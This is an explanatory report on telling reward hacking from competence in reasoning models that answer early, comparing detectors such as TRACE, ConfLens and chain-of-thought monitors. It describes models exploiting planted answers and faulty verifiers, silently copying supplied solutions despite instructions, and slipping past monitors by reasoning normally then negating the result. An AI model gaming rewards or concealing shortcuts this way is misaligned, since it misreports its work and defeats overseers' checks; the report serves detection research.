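# Telling competence from reward hacking when a reasoning model uses little effort

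## Why a model may reach an answer with little reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer earns the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, the verifier compares the response with a known solution, and for programming, it runs the submitted code against tests.

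A reasoning model can often give its final answer long before its written reasoning ends. This can happen because the model took a shortcut, is good at the subject, or saw the same problem in training. Some methods for detecting misbehaviour treat an early answer as a warning sign, on the assumption that the model probably took a shortcut, so anyone judging a flagged response needs a way to tell these cases apart.

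### Rewards and loopholes

The score that drives training is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality the designers wanted to measure but usually cannot compute. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole, a flaw in the scoring or the task, without doing what the task was meant to require.

Moya and colleagues describe the gap between the two rewards using two probabilities. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer which the verifier accepts. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the expected reward is $p_G + p_H$, and training pushes up this sum regardless of how each part changes. Suppose $p_G$ falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while $p_H$ rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The reward rises from 0.70 to 0.85 even though the model gives fewer correct answers. Moya and colleagues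 also prove that even a training record containing every prompt, response and verifier decision cannot show which accepted answers are wrong without outside information about correctness.

A verifier that always judges answers correctly may still provide no information about the reasons behind them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small access policies that allow or block an action based on ten features, where a program can list the true reasons for every decision. When comparing explanations of different quality, a verifier that checks only the decision preferred the worse one at a rate of 0.504, which is about chance. Training a 4-billion-parameter model against that verifier raised the reward to its maximum almost at once, but the quality of the reasons the model cited barely changed, going from 0.731 to 0.714. Access policies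 are very different from school geometry, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject, because a reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model derived that answer, got it by luck or borrowed it.

### A planted answer to a cube problem

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately built loopholes and trained models until the models exploited them. In one set-up, they put the correct answer before each mathematics problem, where it looked like the problem's number. One problem was to count the triangles whose corners are three vertices of a cube and whose sides all have different lengths. The answer is 24, so the prompt began with "24."

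Someone practised in geometry can count these triangles in a few seconds. In a cube with edges of length 1, any two vertices are 1, √2 or √3 apart, depending on whether they are joined by an edge, a face diagonal or a space diagonal through the centre. A triangle with three unequal sides must have one side of each length, so it contains exactly one of the cube's 4 space diagonals. For any space diagonal, each of the 6 remaining vertices is an edge away from one end and a face diagonal away from the other, so it forms such a triangle with that diagonal. There are therefore 4 × 6 = 24 triangles.

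The response that Wang, Joshi and colleagues print reaches a wrong intermediate result and then switches at the end to 24, the planted number, which looks like a student correcting a mistake. They then tried early answering, in which they cut the reasoning off and forced the model to answer at once. The model could already give 24 near the beginning. Without the planted number, a response to the same problem subtracted the 8 equilateral triangles from all 56 and ended at 48. Perhaps the model took "irregular" to mean "not equilateral", in which case 48 correctly answers a different question from the one asked. That response also wrongly said that the cube has eight faces.

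This kind of hacking is implicit, meaning that the chain of thought reads like ordinary work and never mentions the loophole. In explicit hacking, the chain of thought describes the loophole, so a reader can catch it. A model may not mention the loophole even when the prompt asks it to. In the programming version of the experiment, the prompt included a full solution, along with instructions not to use it and to say so if it cheated. The paper prints an example in which the model copied the solution and said nothing. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary from the Munich research centre to which two of the team belong, compares such a model to a student who already has the answer and works backwards to justify it.

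*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives some evidence that a model can reach an answer without doing the calculation it describes. The study traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, researchers found the intermediate step described in the written reasoning, but when it needed the cosine of a large number, they sometimes found no trace of the described calculation. If the prompt contained a hint, the model sometimes chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value. The method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so failing to find a step is weaker evidence than finding one.

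### Effort is not length

As the cube example suggests, effort here means how much of its written reasoning a model needs before it can give the rewarded answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues measure this with the TRACE score, the area under the curve of expected reward against the share of reasoning kept, so a high score means low effort. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, argues that written reasoning serves a model as working memory and that a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This gives a reason to expect such a measure to be informative, since a model that can answer before writing those steps did not need them.

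The length of a chain of thought doesn't reliably separate competence from reward hacking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that during training, length changed in much the same way in models that hacked and models that did not. A hacking model can write a page of plausible steps before giving an answer it had from the start. Models also pad their reasoning on ordinary tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open models by Weiyan Shi and co-authors, in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions.

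The length of a model's reasoning follows a problem's difficulty far too loosely to judge a single response by. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch to find paths through mazes, writing out each step of a standard search algorithm. When they gave it grids with no walls, it produced a valid path in 5 cases out of 100, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Length tracked difficulty fairly well on mazes from the generator used for its training data, but the relation disappeared on some other kinds. A maze model this small is a poor guide to commercial reasoning models. Larger models do only somewhat better. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares five of them with people on a set of visual puzzles and finds correlations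 of 0.16 to 0.30 between the length of a model's reasoning and human response time.

### Six sources of an early answer

One reason a model may reason little is that it has a practised skill. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by running two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the standard method taught in school. That explanation was false even though the model had done the arithmetic, so a mismatch between text and computation does not establish a hack. Models may also write out more than their skill requires. *SenseMath* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems that allow a legitimate shortcut, like computing 99 × 47 as 4,700 − 47. The models used the shortcut in 20% to 39% of responses with ordinary step-by-step prompts, and in 68% to 86% with a prompt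 that encouraged number sense. On the cube problem, the skilled method is to count by space diagonals, which is short enough that a strong model might finish it before writing much.

Retrieval means producing an answer from memory instead of working it out. A model may recall a fact it needs, such as that a cube has 4 space diagonals, or it may recall the whole problem together with its answer. A problem whose answer was stored in training is a memorised item, whether or not the model could solve others like it. Anthropic distinguished the two kinds of retrieval in a small case. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated "Dallas is in Texas" and then "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model, the output changed to Sacramento, which would not have happened if the model had simply recalled a stored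 answer to the whole question. The distinction is less clear for harder problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the maze study, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models may perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. If that is right, much of what looks like skill is partly memory, to varying degrees. The practical difference is then transfer, meaning success on new problems that need the same method but have different answers.

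The answer may also be in the prompt, as it was with the cube. Such leaks happen outside laboratories too. Wang, Joshi and colleagues cite SWE-Bench, a test made of real software repairs, where coding agents found the solution in a later change in the project's history.

A model can also answer early by exploiting a flaw in the verifier, in which case the answer need not be correct. In a second mathematics set-up, the same team had the verifier accept any negative number. One trained model worked its way to 22 and submitted −22. For the cube problem, that verifier would have accepted −24 or −1. A model that has learned the trick needs no reasoning about cubes, so it earns the reward at whatever point it is forced to answer.

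Finally, a model may guess when there are few possible answers. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, treat a small answer space as a loophole in its own right. On true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, a model earns some reward by chance, and it can do better than chance by always picking the option that was most often right in training. The cube problem is harder to guess because it asks for a whole number. If it listed four options, a blind guess would be right one time in four.

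### Which of these is gaming?

Training is meant to produce practised skills and recalled facts, so a model that relies on them is not gaming. Exploiting a verifier that accepts wrong answers is gaming by any definition. Definitions differ on leaked answers. Moya and colleagues define a hack as a response that is accepted but incorrect, so a model that copies the correct answer, 24, from the label is not hacking. For Wang, Joshi and colleagues, the true reward also requires a complete and sound process, so the same response is a hack. The broader definition fits the purpose of training better, because a model that earns its reward by reading labels gets no practice at geometry and will fail when the labels are removed. Guessing is also a hack under this definition, although a single lucky guess is little evidence of a problem. The concern is a habit of guessing that training has reinforced.

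Memorised items are harder to classify, because there may be nothing wrong with the prompt or the verifier. If someone asks the cube question because they want the number, they lose nothing if the model remembers it. But if the question is part of a test of problem solving, or a training set meant to teach it, recall makes the score misleading because the model can answer without solving the problem. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell drew a similar distinction for Quanta Magazine. She argued that the results of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, are useful even though nobody knows quite how it gets them, but that in research more widely, people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the system on the next question. Whether a flagged response matters therefore depends partly on the task's purpose, which we can't learn by measuring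 the model.

### Could it have solved the problem, and did it?

Much confusion comes from running two questions together. Could the model have solved this problem? And did this answer come from solving it? Ability belongs to the model and shows up over many attempts. The source of an answer belongs to one response. On the cube problem, with "24." at the head of the prompt, the combinations look like this:

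| | No shortcut used | Shortcut used |
|---|---|---|
| **Model could solve it** | Counts 4 × 6 and answers 24 | Could have counted, but reads 24 off the label |
| **Model could not solve it** | Usually wrong, as with 48; now and then right by accident | Reads 24 off the label, and fails without it |

A model could also get this problem right by accident. Each of the cube's 6 faces contains 4 right-angled triangles with two equal sides, which also makes 24, so a model that counted these by mistake would still earn the reward without copying anything.

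A model sometimes copies a supplied answer even when it can solve the problem itself. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 1,000 school mathematics problems, of which it solved 782 unaided. When they supplied an answer key that was off by one, the model gave the planted wrong value 272 times. It had failed only 218 problems on its own, so at least 54 of the copied answers were to problems it had previously solved.

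This combination also affects how to read published results. Wang, Joshi and colleagues identify hacking with a counterfactual test, running the same problem again with the suspected loophole removed or made misleading. For leaked answers they used a false hint, which they call stricter than removing the hint. A model that could solve the problem but copies the answer would pass if the hint were removed and fail if it were false, so this test classifies it as hacking. The result therefore shows that the model depended on the hint, but not whether it could have done the geometry. Mixed cases are also possible. A model might count to 24 and treat the label as confirmation, or start counting and stop as soon as the label agrees, and neither case fits neatly into a single cell of the table.

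## Measuring effort by cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed early answering two years before TRACE, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer or whether the model writes it to justify a conclusion it has already reached. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant questions from eight multiple-choice collections and gathered 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences. They then cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model chose the same option as with the full text.

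The results varied widely by subject. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, which covers school science. Lanham and colleagues summarised each collection by the area above its curve, where a small area means that answers stopped changing early. This area was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for ARC Easy. Without any written reasoning, the same model scored 28% on AQuA and 96% on ARC Easy. Across the eight collections, the area shrank as accuracy without reasoning rose, with only one collection slightly out of order.

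Nobody had planted a loophole in these questions, so the early answers probably reflect competence. Two further results support this reading. On seven of the eight collections, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than it changed those of the larger model. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, early answers became more common as models grew and as the sums got easier.

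Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined the simplest version of the test, which compares a model's answer after reasoning with its answer after none. They found that weak models often gave the same answer twice because they favoured a particular letter. They corrected for this by dividing the rate of matching answers by the rate at which a model picked the same letter again after the options were shuffled. Before the correction, the measure had almost no relation to accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.025, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Afterwards the relation was strong ($R^2$ = 0.74), with more accurate models more often giving the same answer with and without reasoning. They concluded that the measure may reflect little beyond a model's accuracy.

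### From early answers to a TRACE score

Wang, Joshi and colleagues turned early answering into a detector that judges one response at a time. For a mathematics problem, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a response and cut its chain of thought at set percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, which force the model to answer at once.
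3. Sample five answers, at a setting that lets them vary.
4. Score each answer with the verifier used in training, including any flaw it has. The average is an estimate of the expected proxy reward at that cut.
5. Plot these averages against the share of reasoning kept and compute the area under the curve. This area is the TRACE score.
6. Compare the score with the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning. If it is higher, flag the response as a hack.

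For programming problems, each cut gets one sampled answer. The answer scores the share of test cases its code passes, or full marks if the code exploits a flaw in the verifier.

One of their examples is about a horse that moves around a chessboard like a knight, gaining and losing carrots. The correct answer is 0. When they cut an honest model's reasoning off at 10%, its five forced answers were 0, 31, 64, 32 and 1, for an average reward of 0.2. None of the five answers was right at the next two cuts, but all five were right by 80%. A model trained to exploit planted answers answered 0 all five times at the 10% cut.

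TRACE scores a forced answer by whether it earns the reward, while Lanham and colleagues checked whether it matched the final answer. The difference matters when the verifier is flawed. Wang and colleagues show this with a model trained on the verifier that accepts any negative number. The model had to find the coefficient of $x^3$ in $(x^2+2x-1)^5$, which is 40. Its forced answers included −10, −40 and −2, and its final answer was −80. These forced answers don't match the final one, so by Lanham and colleagues' test the model had not settled on an answer when its reasoning was cut short. But all these answers earned the reward, so its TRACE score was high.

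This table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic for the cube problem from earlier. One model reads 24 off the label, and the other works it out slowly.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the label | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Works it out | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The trapezoid rule estimates the area by treating the curve as a straight line between neighbouring cuts. Each strip is 0.2 wide, and its area is that width times the average of the rewards at its two edges. For the model that reads the label, the first strip is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the other four are 0.2 each, so

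$$0.18 + 4 \times 0.2 = 0.98.$$

For the model that works it out, the five strips give

$$0 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.38.$$

If the average before training had been 0.45, TRACE would flag the first response and pass the second. It would also flag a model that counted by space diagonals straight away, because that model could produce the same curve as the label reader.

The reasoning behind the threshold is that an untrained model earns its rewards mostly on the easiest problems, so its average score reflects ordinary effort on easy work. A trained model that needs even less effort on harder problems looks suspicious, although the comparison becomes less reliable as the model gets better at the subject.

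### What TRACE detected

Wang and colleagues took their mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, using 24,379 for training and 1,498 for validation and detection. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic coding questions. For each subject, they built one environment with a planted answer and one with a faulty verifier. The faulty programming verifier accepted any code containing the keyword "else". The researchers trained one copy of each model in a clean environment and another with the loophole, and called the loophole-trained copy a hacking model once its reward exceeded the clean copy's. Most of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

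This training worked thoroughly on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. After training with planted answers, the model got 75.2% of the problems right when the prompt contained the correct answer, 19.6% when it contained no answer, and 1.3% when it contained a wrong one. A copy trained without planted answers scored about 27% in all three conditions.

To test the detector, the team ran both copies on prompts containing the loophole and kept only the responses that earned the reward. They labelled a response from the hacking model as a hack if it failed the counterfactual test. For faulty verifiers, this test meant scoring the same response with a correct verifier. The honest responses came from the cleanly trained copy.

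They compared TRACE with monitors, separate language models that read the chain of thought and judge whether it shows exploitation. The results are F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

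which is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either quantity is low. In mathematics, where the monitor had 72 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Model | Planted answer: monitor | Planted answer: TRACE | Faulty verifier: monitor | Faulty verifier: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.755 | 0.964 | 0.830 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.660 | 0.932 | 0.528 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.595 | 0.898 | 0.558 | 0.878 |
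| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.517 | 0.883 | 0.394 | 0.875 |

The monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the text, and larger models made fewer of them. It had particular trouble with models that reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. TRACE's performance also dropped with larger models, but much less.

In programming, TRACE still beat the monitor but scored far lower. With planted solutions, it scored 0.654 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.587 on the next size up, while the monitor scored 0.159 and 0.050. With the faulty verifier, the scores were 0.593 and 0.457. This last comparison excludes the smallest model because it had learned to skip the reasoning altogether, leaving nothing for TRACE to cut or the monitor to read.

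The team also tested detection within a single model, which is closer to how the method would be used in practice. They tested a model trained with planted answers on problems with and without such answers, and counted its correct answers as honest when nothing was planted. In mathematics, TRACE's F1 came close to 1.0, while the monitor's levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE held at about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. In a more realistic version, they planted answers in about a quarter of the training data or gave half of it a faulty verifier. TRACE's F1 rose above 0.8 in both cases soon after hacking began.

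### A version that needs no verifier

TRACE needs to know whether each forced answer earns the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, drop that requirement. Their method, ConfLens, measures how far the model has committed itself to an answer, whatever the answer is. It forces an answer at the end of each reasoning step, as TRACE does at each cut, but it doesn't sample any answers. It looks at the probabilities that the model assigns to the very next token and computes

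$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. This is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, with its sign reversed. A model that is certain of the next token scores 0, and a model that spreads its probability widely has a large negative score. For example, if a model gave one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, $C$ would be about −0.17 (using natural logarithms). If it gave all four 0.25, $C$ would be about −1.39. ConfLens then takes the area under the curve of $C$ across the reasoning steps, and a high area means early commitment.

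The formula covers only the first token of the answer. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, it could assign similar probabilities to 24 and 28 on the cube problem and still look certain, because both begin with 2.

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of shortcut. In the explicit kind, the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is such-and-such, and the model has had no special training. The implicit kind is the planted label that Wang and colleagues used for mathematics, with the solution placed at the start of the prompt for code. In the third, a faulty verifier accepts any multiple of 5 in mathematics, or any answer containing a 2 in code. Besides F1 they report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

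| Task and shortcut | AUROC: ConfLens | AUROC: TRACE | F1: ConfLens | F1: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.658 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| Mathematics, faulty verifier | 0.928 | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.908 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.637 | 0.601 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.774 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.658 |
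| Code, faulty verifier | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.738 |

The two methods perform about equally well in mathematics, and ConfLens is somewhat better in code. (The paper reports the AUROC of 0.928 as 0.904 elsewhere.) ConfLens has a clearer advantage in speed. On this model, it took 0.35 seconds per mathematics problem and 0.21 seconds per code problem, while TRACE, which sampled eight answers at every cut, took 3.82 and 3.71 seconds. Zhang and colleagues put the overall speed-up at about 15 times.

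Another method, asking the model how likely its reasoning was to pass the verifier, mostly failed. In several settings, the model reported less confidence when it was taking a shortcut than when it was not.

ConfLens works without a verifier, but it still needs labelled examples to set the score threshold for classifying a response as a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold for each method that gave the best F1 on a labelled validation set. Someone looking for an unknown loophole has no such set and would probably get lower F1 scores than those in the table. Detection was also harder early in training, when a model had begun to use a shortcut but didn't yet depend on it.

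### How many quick, honest answers were in the tests?

An F1 score does not show how often a detector flags honest work, which is what someone with a flagged response wants to know. F1 is twice the number of hacks caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed hacks. It leaves out the honest responses that the detector correctly passed. TRACE scored 0.932 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. If it caught every hack and the hacking and honest groups were equal in size, it flagged about 15% of the honest responses. But the hacking model earned its reward on about 75% of problems and the clean one on about 27%. If the groups kept those proportions, TRACE could have flagged as many as 40% of the honest responses with the same F1. It could also have flagged none of them, if all its errors were missed hacks.

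A detector that flags everything would score 0.67 with equal groups and about 0.85 with the proportions just given. TRACE's mathematics result is above both figures, while the monitor's 0.660 is slightly below the lower one. The programming results look weaker by this standard, because flagging everything would match TRACE's 0.587 if hacks made up just 42% of the responses.

The make-up of the honest group matters more than its size. TRACE measures how early the reward becomes available, so any quick, honest answer that scores above the threshold is a false alarm. We can therefore infer from a high F1 in mathematics that the honest group contained fairly few such answers, and there are reasons to expect this.

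Wang and colleagues chose hard problems so that models would have a reason to look for loopholes. They filtered Big-Math by how often another model, Llama 3 8B, solved each problem in 64 attempts, with a cut-off success rate of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues, who followed them, describe the 0.1 as a minimum, which would remove hopeless problems and might leave easy ones in. Either way, the problems were hard for the models being tested, since the cleanly trained 3-billion-parameter model solved little more than a quarter of them. MCML summarises the findings by saying that genuine reasoning models need most of their reasoning steps. That describes small models working near the limit of their ability, and Lanham and colleagues had already found the opposite for a large model on school science.

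The honest group could still include some quick answers. The team kept only rewarded responses, so the group contained the problems that the clean model found easiest. In programming, the model may also have answered some problems quickly because it had practiced them, since 896 of the 2,297 problems in the detection set had also been training problems. In the plotted curves, the average pass rate of honest programming responses appears to stay above 0.70 wherever the reasoning is cut. This leaves little room for a hacking model to score higher, which may partly explain the low F1.

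The choice of honest responses also made some of the tests easier. In the main comparison, every hack came from one model and every honest response from another, so any difference between the two models could help the detector. The single-model tests remove that problem. In one of them, a quarter of the data had planted answers, all on olympiad problems, so the honest responses came from other, presumably easier sources. This test comes closest to the question of this report. TRACE scored lower on it than on the simpler single-model test, though that could have other causes, such as the model having learned the shortcut less completely.

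Zhang and colleagues define their groups differently, calling a response a shortcut only if the model fails once they remove the hint. As with any test that only removes the hint, a capable model that accepted the professor's answer could count as honest even though it settled early. This may partly explain their weakest mathematics result, an AUROC of 0.784 for explicit hints. Another possible reason is that some models actually solved those problems quickly. They attribute the lower scores in code to longer answers, but easy problems with quick, honest solutions would have the same effect.

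Neither set of experiments includes a large group of honest responses from a strong model on problems it finds easy. The ARC Easy results suggest what such a group would look like. An area of 0.02 above the curve leaves 0.98 below it, the same area as for the invented model that reads 24 off the label. One measure is based on matching answers and the other on rewards, but at 96% accuracy the difference is small.

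When hacking is rare, most of a detector's flags can be false even if only a modest share of honest answers are quick. Suppose a model produces 1,000 rewarded responses, of which 50 are hacks, and TRACE catches all 50. If 10% of the 950 honest responses are also quick, TRACE flags those 95 too, and about two in three flags are false. If 40% are quick, nearly nine in ten flags are false. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a current reasoning model.

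### Tasks where the score is hard to interpret

Wang and colleagues designed TRACE for tasks in which the model has to explore in writing before it can find the answer. They say that if a model can solve a task in a single pass, without intermediate text, or can guess the answer from the context, the chain of thought becomes a justification written after the model has reached its answer. We should then expect an honest model to score high too.

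They saw a related effect when they trained models on multiple-choice questions and on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. These models relied less on their reasoning. The team thinks the models were probably guessing from the candidate answers, and points to earlier work in which models trained on such questions did badly when the questions changed slightly. That guess is reasonable, but it depends on the results from the changed questions, because a model that had become good at the puzzles could also answer early.

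Overlong reasoning raises the score for a different reason. TRACE measures the share of its text that a model needs, so anything it writes after finding the answer counts as unnecessary. Suppose a model works out the cube problem in 200 tokens and can't answer before then. If it stops at 250 tokens, its score is about 0.2. If it spends another 750 tokens checking the result, its score is about 0.8, although finding the answer took the same work. The experiments left little room for this because they capped responses at 1,024 tokens in mathematics and 600 in programming. When a flagged response comes from a model that writes much longer chains, it helps to find the point where the forced answers become correct and read what comes before it. If that text contains a complete derivation, the high score may come from the checking that follows.

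The threshold can also be too high. If the model was already using hints in the prompt before reinforcement learning, its average score starts high and TRACE will miss some later hacks. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples believed to have no loopholes, or using a percentile instead of the average, but they leave testing to later work. For complicated loopholes, they suggest telling the model to wrap up its reasoning rather than to answer at once, and treating a quick finish as a sign of low effort. This is also only a proposal, and a skilled model could finish quickly without hacking.

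## Checking what the model can answer without written reasoning

The experiments on TRACE and ConfLens did not include many quick, honest answers from a strong model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave two strong models ordinary test questions and found many such answers.

The models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them and examine their internals. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a widely used knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and the team removed questions with known errors, leaving 5,280. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to need several steps of reasoning.

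### Three ways of reading an early answer

The team wanted to know, partway through a response, which option the model was going to choose. They compared three methods:

- **Forced answering** is the early answering of the previous section. The team cut the reasoning off and read the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D.
- **An attention probe** is a small classifier that predicts the final choice from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads and writes. The probe draws on the activations for all the text so far.
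- **A monitor**, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text. It named the option that the model seemed to be settling on, or gave no prediction if the text showed no leaning. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

All three methods predict the model's final choice, which may be wrong. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU responses, the best probe predicted that choice correctly 88% of the time, compared with about 28% by chance. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was correct only 32% of the time.

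On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, while the monitor could not do so until much later. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance for R1 and improved together as the reasoning went on.

The team measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during a response. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took its slope at every 5% of the response, and averaged the difference between the slopes. This average is close to 0 if the text and the model's internal state move towards the answer together. It is large if the probe is already near its maximum accuracy while the monitor's accuracy is still rising.

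| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Two curves that start far apart but rise at the same speed also have a gap of 0 on this measure, so the team looked at the starting levels too.

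Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it had not. They conclude that models do this more on easy questions than on hard ones. The contrast is clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard questions was still more than half its gap on the easy ones. The probes worked less well when the team transferred them from MMLU to GPQA, especially for GPT-OSS, but that can't be the whole explanation, because forced answering uses no probe and shows the same pattern. A strong model may not need to work everything out in writing even on graduate-level questions.

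### Responses that were settled from the start

In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses (41%), the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning, including at the start. The same was true for 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 responses (24%).

One question given to R1 asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

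On a question about Python, by contrast, the written reasoning changed R1's answer. R1 first leaned towards the answer that would have been right in an older version of the language, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the reasoning took into account that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A detector that looked only at the middle of the response would have wrongly classified the answer as settled.

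The text gives some evidence of the difference. The monitor also counted the steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. R1 did this in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. In a 40-step response, that is about 0.8 such steps versus 1.8, a difference too small to classify a single response.

The larger the model, the earlier in its reasoning its final answer could generally be predicted. The team repeated the MMLU analysis on four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's answer was hard to predict until the second half of its reasoning. The other three were fairly similar to one another, and the full R1's answer could be predicted much earlier than any of theirs. The team thinks this is because bigger models store more knowledge in their weights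 and so have less to work out. Lanham and colleagues had seen the same trend in 2023.

### What an effort detector would have made of them

None of these questions had a planted loophole, but TRACE would still have flagged a large share of R1's responses. This is because a model that answers correctly wherever its reasoning is cut off gets a TRACE score close to 1, which is above almost any threshold. ConfLens would also give these responses high scores.

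The false-alarm rate would probably have been around two in five for R1 on MMLU, before counting the responses that settled slightly later. This is an estimate because the 215 responses were selected by the probe's confidence, not by forced answers, though the two agreed closely. A wrong answer earns no reward under a sound verifier, and some of the confident answers must have been wrong, but probably not many. When the team stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

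In the previous section's invented example, a rate of 40% among honest responses made nearly nine in ten flags false. A 40% rate is realistic for a strong model on a knowledge test. R1 on GPQA would have produced far fewer false alarms.

Wang and colleagues designed TRACE for tasks that require written exploration. But the comparison of model sizes shows that whether a task requires it depends on the model as well as the task, so someone with a single flagged response may not know whether the model needed to explore in writing.

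We can't tell from the study how much of this was skill. MMLU and GPQA are public, so the models may have seen some of the questions during training, and Boppana and colleagues themselves think that MMLU mostly tests recall. But they did show that a model can reach an answer early without exploiting a loophole.

Models can also solve a growing range of problems without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. Tests of what last year's model could solve without written reasoning are therefore a poor guide to what this year's model can solve.

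### How a child decides whether to calculate

Psychologists who study arithmetic have long had to interpret quick answers. A child who immediately answers "3" to 2 + 1 may have memorized the sum, counted very fast, or guessed.

Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes a computer simulation of how young children add. For each sum, the simulation stores links of different strengths to several possible answers, including wrong ones. For 2 + 1, the link to 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00, which Siegler calls a peaked distribution. The distribution for 3 + 5 is flat because several answers have weak links and none stands out.

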